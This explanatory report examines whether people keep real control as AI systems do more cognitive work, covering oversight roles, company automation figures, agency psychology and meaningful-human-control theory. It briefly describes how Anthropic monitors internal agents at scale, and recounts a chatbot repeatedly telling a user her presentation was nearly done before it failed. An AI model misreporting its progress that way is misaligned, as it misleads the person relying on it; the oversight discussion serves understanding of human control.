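# The feeling of control and actual control: whether people stay in charge as machines do more of the thinking

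## How much thinking machines now do

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do a good deal of mental work, such as looking up information, analysing data, writing, programming and recommending decisions. People direct this work, approve it and rely on it. It is harder to tell whether they also control the results, and they may feel more or less in control than they are.

Suppose a manager signs a quarterly report on which suppliers her company should keep. One AI system searches the contracts, compares the prices and writes the twenty pages, and a second checks the figures. The manager chooses the topic, reads the summary, changes a sentence and signs. She has the recognised right to decide, will have to answer for the report if it is wrong, and may well think of it as hers. But if the first system dropped a good supplier early in its search, she would not learn this from the summary.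 Judging whether she is in charge of the report has to start with how much of the thinking she handed over, and which parts.

### Handing work over and watching it done

Cognitive work is work that consists of thinking, including finding things out, analysing, drafting, planning, judging and deciding. People have long handed parts of it to tools. Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to a tool while keeping judgement over the result, as when someone does long division on a calculator. Cognitive surrender means adopting the machine's answer with little or no scrutiny. Delegation goes further than offloading because the person also hands over some of the choices within the task, as when a director tells a secretary to sort out a trip to Lyon.

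How much a person can delegate depends on the system. An AI assistant, such as a chatbot, answers a request, and the person decides what to do with the answer. An AI agent takes a goal and works towards it in many steps, such as searching, writing files and running programs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the same distinction in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, and add that agents produce intermediate steps faster than a user can meaningfully review them.

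They define human oversight as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. An overseer can have one of three roles. A person in the loop approves each step, such as deleting a file or sending a letter, before the agent takes it. A person on the loop lets the system act without approval, but watches it and steps in when something looks wrong. A person over the loop sets the aims and limits beforehand and reviews totals afterwards, such as error rates, costs and complaints. Usage varies, and Mitchell and colleagues apply "in the loop" to anyone who takes an active part in a system's operation, including people who only label data for it. The manager with her supplier report approved only one step out of perhaps several hundred, so although she appears to be in the loop because nothing goes out without her signature, she was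 at best over the loop for all the other steps.

A large organisation mixes these positions. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports figures from Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor screened every action before it ran, and blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion decisions that Anthropic analysed that month. Another system checked the records afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 cases a week reached a person. Anthropic's engineers also see the work of the agents they direct, so people see more than those 50 cases. Still, people cannot be in the loop for a billion decisions, and at that scale machines also do most of the monitoring.

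### What "most" could mean

The claim that machines do most of a society's cognitive work, or soon will, could mean three things. It could mean that machines produce most of the output, such as reports, programs and analyses. It could mean that they replace most of the thinking time people would need to do everything themselves. Or it could mean that they make most of the consequential decisions, those that change how things turn out.

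Measuring the machine's share by output, by time and by decisions can give quite different answers for the same piece of work. In a hypothetical version of the supplier report, the system wrote 19 of the 20 pages, or 95%. The report would have taken people 40 hours without the system and took them 16 with it, so the machine replaced 60% of the time. People made seven of the ten choices that settled what the report would recommend, which leaves 30% for the machine. The machine's share can also be higher by decisions than by output, as when a person types every word of a report whose question, evidence and recommendation all came from an AI system.

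Decisions bear most directly on control, and they are the hardest to count. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) attempts to count them in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning or execution, and credited it to the user or to Claude. Planning covers the goal, the general approach and the test for being finished, while execution covers details such as the choice of files, code and commands. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

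Whether people make most of the decisions in these sessions depends on how planning and execution are weighted. People would make 45% of all decisions if a session held equal numbers of each kind, 30% if it held four execution decisions for each planning decision, and 70% if only planning counted. Anthropic also left out non-interactive use, where no one trades messages with the agent as it works. It says such use is a substantial share of activity, so the human share across all use may well be lower.

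*Research acceleration* (2026), by ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, reports that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, counting eight hours as a workday. Agents therefore accounted for about three quarters of the combined hours, though this is only a rough measure of the human thinking time they replaced, because an hour of agent time need not replace an hour of human time. Yet high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, and people still set the research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

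Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which the company gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: how well can a weaker model supervise a stronger one? The score measured progress from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of computing, and designed every experiment themselves. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which accounted for very little of the output or time but set the goal for the rest of the work. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

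### The current figures

Companies have published the most data on computer code. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *Cloud Next '26* in April that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it. The share was 50% the previous autumn, and Fortune (2024) reported more than a quarter in October 2024. Anthropic says Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure counts lines that went into production. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

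Claude's share of the code can rise without people writing any less. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% is about 1.6 times everything that engineer merged per day in 2024. This estimate is rough, since Claude's share is somewhat above 80% and some of the remainder is auto-generated. But it suggests that much of Claude's code adds to what people were already writing rather than replacing it.

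Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" is a level on Anthropic's version of a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI listed over sixty tasks that go into building frontier AI and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. On Anthropic's version, Mint explains, AL0 means no AI involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. AL5 is full autonomy with no human in the loop. More than 90% of the company's AI research and development is at AL3 or above, and none is at AL5.

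So "leads" describes a system that carries out most of a task somebody else gave it. In ordinary speech, the one who leads picks the goal, and press coverage tends towards that meaning. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, for example, describes the chatbot as driving the work. The measurement also has problems. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company itself admits that there is no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

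Figures for the wider public are coarser and measure only use. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. These users make up over half the population in some countries, but probably less than 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The total counts a person who asks a chatbot for one recipe a week the same as a person who runs agents all day, so adoption is weak evidence of how much of the thinking any one person still does.

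Nearly all the figures on automated AI research come from the companies that sell the systems. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

### Signs of slower change

Some of the same companies have also published contrary evidence. At OpenAI over the last six months, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. An agent that needs a person to step in halfway through such a task does a large share of the work, but the person is still directing it. Anthropic's Economic Index report, which tracks how customers use Claude, finds that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

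The code figures are also lower outside the AI companies. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* puts Claude Code at 4.5% of public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share software. This is only loosely comparable with Anthropic's 80%, because commits are not lines and other firms' tools also write code, but it does show how unrepresentative Anthropic is.

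Producing more code is not the same as getting more done. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in its code almost certainly overstates the true gain. In March 2026 it polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its newest model as they would with no AI, which the company suspects is also too high. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a blog post guessing that even with AI writing 90% of code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value.

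Part of the explanation is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. Under this rule, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If a project takes eight days of programming and two of deciding and reviewing, a machine that programs instantly makes the project only five times as fast. Anthropic reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck.

### How fast the share could move

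How soon machines do half of all cognitive work depends heavily on how fast their output grows. Suppose they start at 5%, measured by output, and human output stays constant. Machines reach half when their output has grown nineteenfold, from 5 units to 95 for every 95 from people. That takes about 2.7 years if machine output triples every year (ln 19 / ln 3) and about 7.3 years if it grows by half every year (ln 19 / ln 1.5).

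| Years from the start | Machine share, output tripling yearly | Machine share, output growing 1.5-fold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 14% | 7% |
| 2 | 32% | 11% |
| 3 | 59% | 15% |
| 5 | 93% | 29% |
| 8 | over 99% | 57% |

The starting share matters fairly little. If machines start at 1%, they take 4.2 years to pass half in the tripling case, a delay of only a year and a half. The change also comes late. Eight months before machines pass half in that case, people still do two thirds of the work.

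At Google, the ratio of machine-written to human-written code has tripled twice, from about one to three in October 2024 to one to one in autumn 2025, and then to three to one in April 2026. The first tripling took roughly a year and the second roughly half a year. But Google is a software company that builds its own AI, so its figures are no guide to how fast the ratio might change at a hospital or a law firm.

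Forecasts of AI progress vary widely, partly because people forecast different things. Bengio and colleagues say that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at current rates, or accelerate dramatically, and they do not pick one of these paths. Anthropic expects that, if the trend holds, AI systems could manage tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher is a goal rather than a forecast.

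The shortest timelines depend on AI speeding up its own development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, examined Anthropic's internal data and found the company developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. He writes that, on a naive extrapolation, AI systems that build their own successors may be less than a year away, but he grants that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check the step the extrapolation depends on most.

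Much of the disagreement is about whether models will improve at judging what is worth doing as they have at writing code. Anthropic ran a small test of this using 129 moments at which its own researchers had gone down a wrong path. It showed models the work up to that point and had another copy of Claude judge whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

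## What the feeling of control is and what produces it

The feeling of control is a person's experience or belief that they are steering what happens. Someone who flicks a switch and sees a lamp come on feels, without thinking about it, that they lit it. The manager who signs the supplier report may get the feeling by thinking back over what she asked for and what she changed, and concluding that the recommendation is hers. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency", the experience of causing an action and its effects, for both cases.

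### An immediate feeling and a later judgement

*The experience of agency* (Synofzik, Vosgerau and Voss, 2013) distinguishes a feeling of agency from a judgement of agency. The feeling is an automatic sense of being the one who acted, as when someone switches on a lamp. The judgement is a belief about who caused an event, based on both that feeling and background knowledge, such as knowing that nobody else was in the room.

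According to the comparator model, the feeling of control depends on prediction. When the brain commands a muscle to move, it keeps a copy of the command and uses it to predict what the movement will look and feel like. If the prediction matches what the senses then pick up, the brain registers the movement as the person's own; otherwise, it registers an outside cause. The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued instead that people mostly infer that they caused an event, either as it happens or afterward. In his account, the inference is strongest when they thought of the action beforehand, the action matched that thought, and nothing else could have caused the event.

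Neither prediction nor inference explains every case. In one of Wegner's experiments, participants kept their arms at their sides while someone behind them reached forward through the sleeves of a smock. They reported a sense of control over the other person's arms, particularly when they heard instructions announcing each movement. Prediction can't explain this, because the participants weren't moving their arms and so had no motor command to predict from. Inference is too slow to explain how people tell at every moment which sensations come from their own movements. Crickets can also distinguish their own sounds from other sounds, presumably without reasoning.

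Synofzik and colleagues therefore propose that the brain combines both kinds of cue and weights each by its reliability. Predictions from motor commands usually count most because they are fast and precise. When they are weak or missing, the brain relies more on what happens after the action, including whether the outcome was pleasant.

If this is right, few of the signals that produce the feeling of control are available when someone works through an AI system. The manager's brain can use her motor commands to predict the letters that appear as she types a request, but not the contents of a twenty-page report. Her feeling of control over the report has to come from Wegner's cues. She had the topic in mind, and the report fits it. The AI system is an obvious rival cause, which should weaken her inference that she produced the report, though perhaps less so once she has edited a sentence and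 put her name on the front.

People can also feel in control of a bodily movement when they aren't. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* describes neurosurgical patients who took movements for their own even though electrical stimulation of brain areas involved in preparing movement had produced them. Stimulating the primary motor area, which sends commands towards the muscles, could instead produce movements that felt imposed from outside.

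### How experimenters measure it

Experimenters measure the judgement by asking participants to rate, usually on a scale, how far they caused an event or felt in control of it. The answers depend on what people take the question to mean. For example, users answering the questionnaire in *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) had to say whether features of an AI tool preserved or diminished "my sense of agency", a phrase few people use about themselves.

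The feeling is harder to measure, because asking people about it invites a judgement. Most experimenters use intentional binding, in which people perceive an action and its effect as closer together in time when the action is voluntary. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the original method. A participant watches a clock hand that goes round every 2.56 seconds, presses a key whenever they like, and reports where the hand was when they pressed. In other trials they hear a tone and report its time. Then the key press triggers the tone, and the participant again reports the time of one or the other. If they now place the press 15 milliseconds later than when they pressed without a tone, and the tone 40 milliseconds earlier than when it sounded alone, the binding is the combined shift of 55 milliseconds. A quicker method is to have people estimate the gap directly.

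Binding became a measure of agency because it seemed to need a voluntary action. *Beyond the "urge to move"* notes that binding does not occur when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the finger move. But such a pulse is strange and abrupt, and the movement it causes may differ from a voluntary press in more ways than lacking intention.

Suzuki and colleagues (2019), in *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action*, tested intentional binding in virtual reality. Participants pressed a button, watched a virtual hand press it, or saw it move by itself. Binding was as strong when they only watched the hand as when they pressed the button themselves. Suzuki and colleagues concluded that binding reflects the perception that one event caused another, regardless of who acted.

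Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, suspected that people's answers in that experiment had drifted towards the average because the gaps varied at random. They ran a similar experiment with 26 people, but grouped gaps of the same length together. The gaps averaged 467 milliseconds. People estimated them at 271 when they pressed the button themselves, 335 when they watched a virtual hand and 308 when the button moved alone. Two further attempts, one a direct replication, also failed to reproduce the 2019 result. However, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, compared voluntary movements, passive movements and outside events that people could predict about equally well. Estimates were no shorter for voluntary than for passive movements, but they were shorter for both than for the outside events.

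So a short estimated gap is unreliable evidence that someone felt they caused an effect, and it poorly predicts what they would say if asked. The review *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism* reports weak correlations between binding and people's ratings of their own agency, and suggests that the two may measure different levels of agency. *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* tested six combinations of movement and delay, and found a correlation only for active movements with the shortest delay, a fifth of a second. Ratings are the better guide to whether people believe they are in charge of a report or a program, if only because nobody can measure binding when the effect comes twenty minutes after the action.

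### Lottery tickets and the illusion of control

The best-known evidence that people feel more control than they have comes from Langer's *The Illusion of Control* (1975). Langer defined the illusion as an expectancy of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant", and predicted that features of skilled activities, such as choice and competition, would produce it in games of chance. In her second study, some participants in a lottery chose their ticket and others were handed one. Every ticket had the same chance of winning. When the experimenter later offered to buy the tickets back, the choosers wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Choosers were also twice as likely to refuse to sell.

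The price gap is large, but a high price doesn't necessarily mean that a person expects to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that the tickets showed football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose may have liked their ticket more. They may also have expected to regret selling a ticket they had picked if it won.

Klusowski and colleagues expected the effect to be robust, and then ran 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In the first, people either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won if the computer drew one of them. On a nine-point scale, choosers rated their chance of winning at 5.49 and the others at 5.45. When people could bet part of a 50-cent bonus on a number, both groups bet 21 cents on average. Hiding the odds made no difference either.

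They also found that choice could appear to create an illusion without doing so. Suppose 30% of people privately believe that the middle one of three tickets is lucky. If people can choose their ticket, all the believers take the middle one, and 30% of choosers say their ticket is more likely to win than the others. If the experimenter assigns tickets at random, only a third of the believers get the middle one, so only 10% of people say this. Choosers seem more prone to the illusion, even though choosing did not change what anyone believed.

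The last experiment was designed to separate the two. People were told that three boxes were equally likely to hold a $1 prize, then asked how likely each box was to hold it. Some answered before anyone picked a box. Monson, James and colleagues (2024) repeated this with 3,064 people in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*.

| Share who gave the boxes unequal chances | Klusowski and colleagues | Monson and colleagues |
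|---|---|---|
| Asked before any box was picked | 24% | 21% |
| Asked after receiving a random box | 36% | 22% |
| Asked after choosing a box | 19% | 22% |

About a fifth of people held false beliefs about the boxes, whether or not they had chosen. In Monson and colleagues' data, passive superstition, such as belief in horoscopes, predicted these beliefs well. Earlier doubts had attracted less attention. *the illusion of the illusion of control*, a 2015 blog post, cites a 1995 article by Kühberger and others, who failed in four attempts to replicate findings of this kind.

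Langer's explanation of her lottery result therefore looks weak. Choosing between identical options doesn't seem to make people think they can beat the odds. This doesn't settle whether people overrate their control when their choices appear to have consequences, as choices in most software do.

### Choices people did not make and settings that do nothing

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues reported a more troubling case, choice blindness, in 2005. They showed each participant two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then handed over the chosen photograph so that the participant could explain the choice. In some rounds they secretly handed over the rejected face instead. Participants missed most of the swaps and defended choosing the face in front of them, sometimes by pointing to features that only that face had.

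These participants made a real choice that did not determine what they got, yet they judged that it had. The experiment tested preferences formed in seconds with nothing at stake, and people would surely notice if a surgeon operated on the wrong knee. But many of the small decisions in delegated work involve similarly weak preferences. A person who asked for a cautious summary and received a slightly bolder one might defend the bolder one just as readily.

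People can even be wrong about when they made a choice. In *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, participants were asked to quickly pick one of several options in their heads before one was highlighted at random. When the highlight came soon enough, they reported having picked that option more often than chance would predict, and believed they had chosen before it was highlighted.

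People can also misjudge how much control software settings give them. Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a social media feed with or without settings to adjust what appeared. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, and it made no difference whether the settings worked or behaved at random. This doesn't show that people felt in control, but it does mean that satisfaction with a set of controls is poor evidence that the controls do anything.

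A placebo effect doesn't always last once people do the task. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) describes people who did a pointing task with sham AI support. They expected to perform better with it, but their ratings afterwards were no different. One likely reason for the contrast is that people pointing at targets can see whether they hit them, whereas people reading a feed never see the posts it left out.

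A small amount of real control also has a disproportionate effect. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' test scores and offered them an imperfect algorithm. People were much more willing to use it if they could adjust its forecasts, and only a little less willing when they were limited to slight changes. They seem to have cared more about having some say than about how much they had.

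*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) gives more examples. Users of a system that recommended academic citations judged the same recommendations more relevant if they could adjust the system's weightings. Giving users control can also backfire. People who only correct a system's mistakes may come to underrate its accuracy, and people whose feedback seems to change nothing can end up more frustrated than if they had no controls. A company that wanted to make users feel in control with little effort would do best to offer settings whose effects are hard to check.

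### Help that lowers the feeling

People can also feel less control than they have. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes a 2012 experiment in which Coyle and colleagues varied how much a computer helped people with a task. A little help left people's sense of agency intact, but a lot of help lowered it, even when it got them to their goals. Berberian and colleagues reported similar results for automated air traffic control, also in 2012.

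The participants' weaker sense of making the result happen was not necessarily an error. When a computer does most of the steering, the person contributes less, and the participants may have noticed this. Whether the result followed their wishes is a separate question, and it did, judged by whether they reached their goals.

Ordinary chatbot users report something similar. In the survey behind *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 153 users rated their satisfaction at an average of 4.22 on a five-point scale and their feeling of control at 3.33. The two ratings correlated only moderately (0.32), so each accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other. Many users were satisfied with the results but didn't feel in control of them. The survey recorded only what users felt, so it can't show how much control they actually had.

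### Telling a computer what to do

People mostly control AI systems by instruction, and Didion and colleagues tested what that feels like in a much simpler setting. In their first experiment, a participant pressed a key, a beep followed, a synthetic voice named a direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. Each gap lasted less than a second. The 35 participants whose data they analysed judged the gap between key press and beep to be shorter than it was, and the gap between voice and movement longer. On the usual interpretation of binding, they felt they had caused the beep but not the movement.

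The movement of a square means little to people, so the second experiment used a game. Participants won or lost ten points depending on whether a ghost moved left or right. In one condition, they pressed an arrow key and the voice repeated their choice. In the other, they pressed the space bar and the computer picked a direction at random. The 47 people in the analysis judged the gap between key press and voice to be about 42 milliseconds shorter than it was. They showed no binding between the voice and the movement, whether or not they had chosen the direction.

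Didion and colleagues also asked participants directly how far they had caused the ghost to move. After rounds with the arrow keys, which gave them a choice, most said it was largely their doing. After rounds with the space bar, which didn't, most said it was not. The researchers conclude that designers who want people to take responsibility for what computers do at their request can't rely on instinct. They suggest adding friction, meaning small obstacles that make people stop and think about what they are asking for.

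The finding about instinct depends on what binding measures. In both experiments, the last gap started with a voice from the computer while the participant sat still. Kong and colleagues found less compression after outside events than after bodily movements, and intention made no difference. On their account, binding should be weaker after a voice, whatever the participants felt about the ghost. The finding about judgement doesn't have this problem. The judgements were also correct, since the arrow keys controlled where the ghost went and the space bar did not.

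The ghost moved in plain view, within about a second and in one of two directions. This is very different from an AI agent working for an hour on a loosely worded goal. A person who asks an agent to find the best supplier has no comparable view of what their instruction did.

### Why people choose AI help

Chatbot users nonetheless often describe themselves as more capable. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore in 2025 through video diaries and long interviews. They asked about agency in the broad sense of being able to shape one's life and surroundings, not about control over the chatbot. Most participants linked their use of AI to gains in agency. A man in Singapore whose son is autistic said he could now test clinicians' expertise and no longer felt out of control.

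These gains seemed to matter more to them than mistakes. A business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it told her several times that the work was nearly done. It failed ten hours before the meeting, and she made the slides herself. She kept using it because she credited it with helping her in much larger matters, including leaving a cult. People with unstable lives tended to report the largest gains. Some people with secure lives and strong self-confidence reported none. Few people felt more able to influence governments, the labour market or AI itself.

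Beacock and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory, or may be confidence without new skills. Every main participant used a chatbot daily, so the sample was unlikely to include people who had tried one and felt diminished by it. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, funded the work and employs several of the researchers. The interviews are good evidence of how committed users see themselves, but less so of what AI does to people in general.

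Users also tend to see themselves as in control. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), an interview study of people who turn to AI for emotional support, 21 participants said they were aware of their control over the conversation. Many concluded that the user would be mainly at fault if something went wrong. That belief is very convenient for companies that sell chatbots, and it assumes that users can foresee what their prompts will produce.

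*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 people in the United States about handing everyday and work tasks to AI. In their written answers, many favoured letting AI do large parts of a task while they kept oversight, approval or the final decision. People were more willing to automate if they trusted the AI or expected to save money, and less willing if they feared losing personal fulfilment. The survey recorded preferences and didn't test whether making the final decision gives a person much control once a machine has done everything before it.

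People can also misjudge how much time AI will save them. In the experiments reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants predicted that simple tasks would take them 43.3 seconds with AI, but they took 86.2. Those who had used AI in an earlier phase used it more often later and were more inclined to believe that it was faster. This research measured time and effort, not control, but it weakens the common inference that if people keep using an AI system, it must serve them as well as they think.

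### Whether the feeling is worth having

A feeling of control might be good for people even if it is mistaken. The classic evidence is a nursing home study by Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin (1976). Residents on one floor were told that they were responsible for their own lives and could choose a plant to look after. Residents on another floor were told that the staff were responsible for them, and were given plants that the nurses watered. The first group became more alert and active, and a follow-up the next year reported fewer deaths among them.

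The study was small, with few deaths, and it compared two floors rather than individuals assigned at random, so differences between the floors could explain some of the result. It also can't separate the feeling of control from control itself. The residents who felt more responsible actually had a plant to water and choices to make, and the benefit may have come from the activity.

In Martin Seligman's early experiments on learned helplessness, some dogs could stop an electric shock by pressing a panel, while others received the same shocks but could not stop them. Many of the second group later failed to escape shocks they could easily have avoided. Because both groups had received the same shocks, the difference came from control. But the dogs that did better had actual control, so the experiments also provide little evidence about the value of an illusion of control.

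MindBlog's *The Physiology of Agency in the Age of AI* (2026) applies this to AI and suggests that people who mostly approve a machine's proposals might suffer physically. The post gives no data on AI users, and its author put it together mainly from text that Claude generated. The comparison is also strained, because Seligman's dogs could not prevent something painful, whereas people who hand work to an AI system often get what they wanted.

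Better support comes from experiments that gave people only an illusion of control. The illusion made them persist longer at discouraging tasks, which helps someone relearning to walk after a stroke but harms someone at a slot machine. The feeling seems to be worth having mainly where persistence helps, and to judge where that is, people need some knowledge of how much control they have.

The feeling of control is evidence of control only if people have it more often when they are in control than when they are not. Suppose half of all people control an outcome, and 90% of them feel that they do, as do 60% of the people who don't control it. Then the share of people who feel in control and actually are is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60%. Learning that someone feels in control therefore raises the chance that they are in control only slightly, from 50% to 60%. If both groups felt in control equally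 often, the chance would stay at 50%.

How well the feeling of control reflects actual control depends heavily on what people can see. Players in the ghost game saw the result of every key press, and their judgements matched the facts. People reading a feed could not see what it had left out, and were as happy with fake settings as with real ones. The manager is much more like the feed readers, because the system provides a summary but no list of the suppliers it dropped.

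## What actual control consists of

The manager can't settle whether she controls the supplier report by asking herself how it feels. She needs to look at what determines the report and what she could do about it. Actual control is the power to steer an outcome, and it depends on five conditions:

- Responsiveness: had the person wanted something else, the outcome would have been different.
- Understanding: the person knows enough about the options and their effects to choose between them.
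- Intervention: the person can notice an error and correct it in time.
- Ownership: the wishes that guide the choice are the person's own, and do not come from the system that the person is trying to steer.
- Withdrawal: the person can take the task back, or go elsewhere, at a bearable cost.

The five conditions combine ideas from the debate over autonomous weapons, political philosophy and the economics of organisations, and no single source contains them all. Each condition comes in degrees, and a person can meet them for one outcome but not for another. For example, the manager probably controls the topic of her report but has much less control over which suppliers it considers.

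### Meaningful human control

In the 2010s, diplomats and campaigners demanded that people keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that choose their own targets. The phrase won wide support, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough for meaningful control. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack, but has too little information and too few options to influence what happens.

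Their theory adapts an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. An agoraphobic man may see someone outside who needs rescuing, accept that he ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. The process behind his behaviour doesn't respond to his reasons. A brainwashed person's behaviour may respond to reasons, but those reasons are someone else's.

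Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that its behaviour would change if either did. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which they illustrate with a tennis match. A viewer watching Federer play Nadal at Wimbledon goes to get a coffee, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, switches off and concludes that Federer has won. But rain had stopped play, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final. Federer does go on to win, so the belief is true, but the viewer would have believed the same if Federer had lost.

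Machines can also be right by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, because most of the wolf photographs had it. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An AI system that always recommends the cheapest supplier will satisfy a manager who wants the cheapest. She won't find out that its recommendations don't depend on her wishes unless she wants something else, such as a better safety record. Changing the request and seeing whether the result changes to match is a better test of responsiveness than her satisfaction.

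The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also realise that others may hold them responsible for those effects. Nobody satisfies the condition if a weapon's programmers know its limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same split could easily arise in an office if the vendor knows how often its system drops good suppliers, but the manager who answers for the report does not.

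People can gain the necessary understanding well before they act. When two aircraft are about to collide, pilots normally follow the collision-avoidance system because they have no time to think. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that pilots should check beforehand whether the system will let them do what they ought to do, though they have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for much of this. Similarly, the manager needs to know that a language model may discard suppliers early on and how to find out which ones, but she doesn't need to know how the model works.

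A system can be under meaningful human control without a particular person, such as its user, controlling it. It can satisfy the tracking condition by responding to designers or legislators, as when a self-driving car obeys traffic law against its passenger's wishes. A company could therefore have a great deal of control over an AI system while the system's users had almost none. Control also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions.

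The five conditions include the understanding that tracing requires, but not the awareness of responsibility. That awareness may motivate a person to step in, but it doesn't give them the power to do so.

### Noticing an error in time

A person's position in a process limits what they can correct. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) compares a person in the loop to a gate and a person on the loop to a switch. The two positions lead to different results when the person does nothing. On an influential scale of automation, a level 5 computer acts only with approval, while a level 6 computer allows a limited time for a veto before it acts. That one level determines whether the computer waits or goes ahead if the person falls asleep.

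The manager can block what she is asked to sign, even if she signs routinely. But Baum and Laux stress that people also need the capacity, information and authority to make their position effective. The manager has the authority but lacks the information.

Some errors happen too fast for anyone to correct. When a car brakes automatically in an emergency, it finishes before the driver could object. But the driver may be able to adjust how sensitive the brakes are, see how the car behaves, and adjust them again, which gives the driver some control over later stops, though not the current one. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory control, and think it may remain workable for AI agents that act too quickly and on too large a scale for people to check each step.

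To notice a machine's error, a person also needs information from another source. Baum and Laux contrast a radiologist, who sees both the scan itself and what the AI system flagged, with a surgeon, who sees the organs beneath the tissue through a digital overlay. Both may have full authority to overrule the machine, but if the overlay shows a blood vessel in the wrong place, the surgeon has much less to check it against.

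### Wishes of one's own

The ownership condition comes from Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process be the person's own, but applies only to wishes. Everyone's wishes come from somewhere, and people reasonably regard a taste they picked up from a friend as theirs. The problem arises when the system that is supposed to follow a person's wishes also produces them.

Suppose the manager asks the AI system what matters most in a supplier. It answers "delivery speed", she agrees, and it ranks the suppliers by speed. The report now responds perfectly to her wishes, but this gives her little power, because the system supplied the wish as well as the ranking. She could still make the wish her own by weighing speed against price and safety, and keeping speed as her priority only if she found good reasons to.

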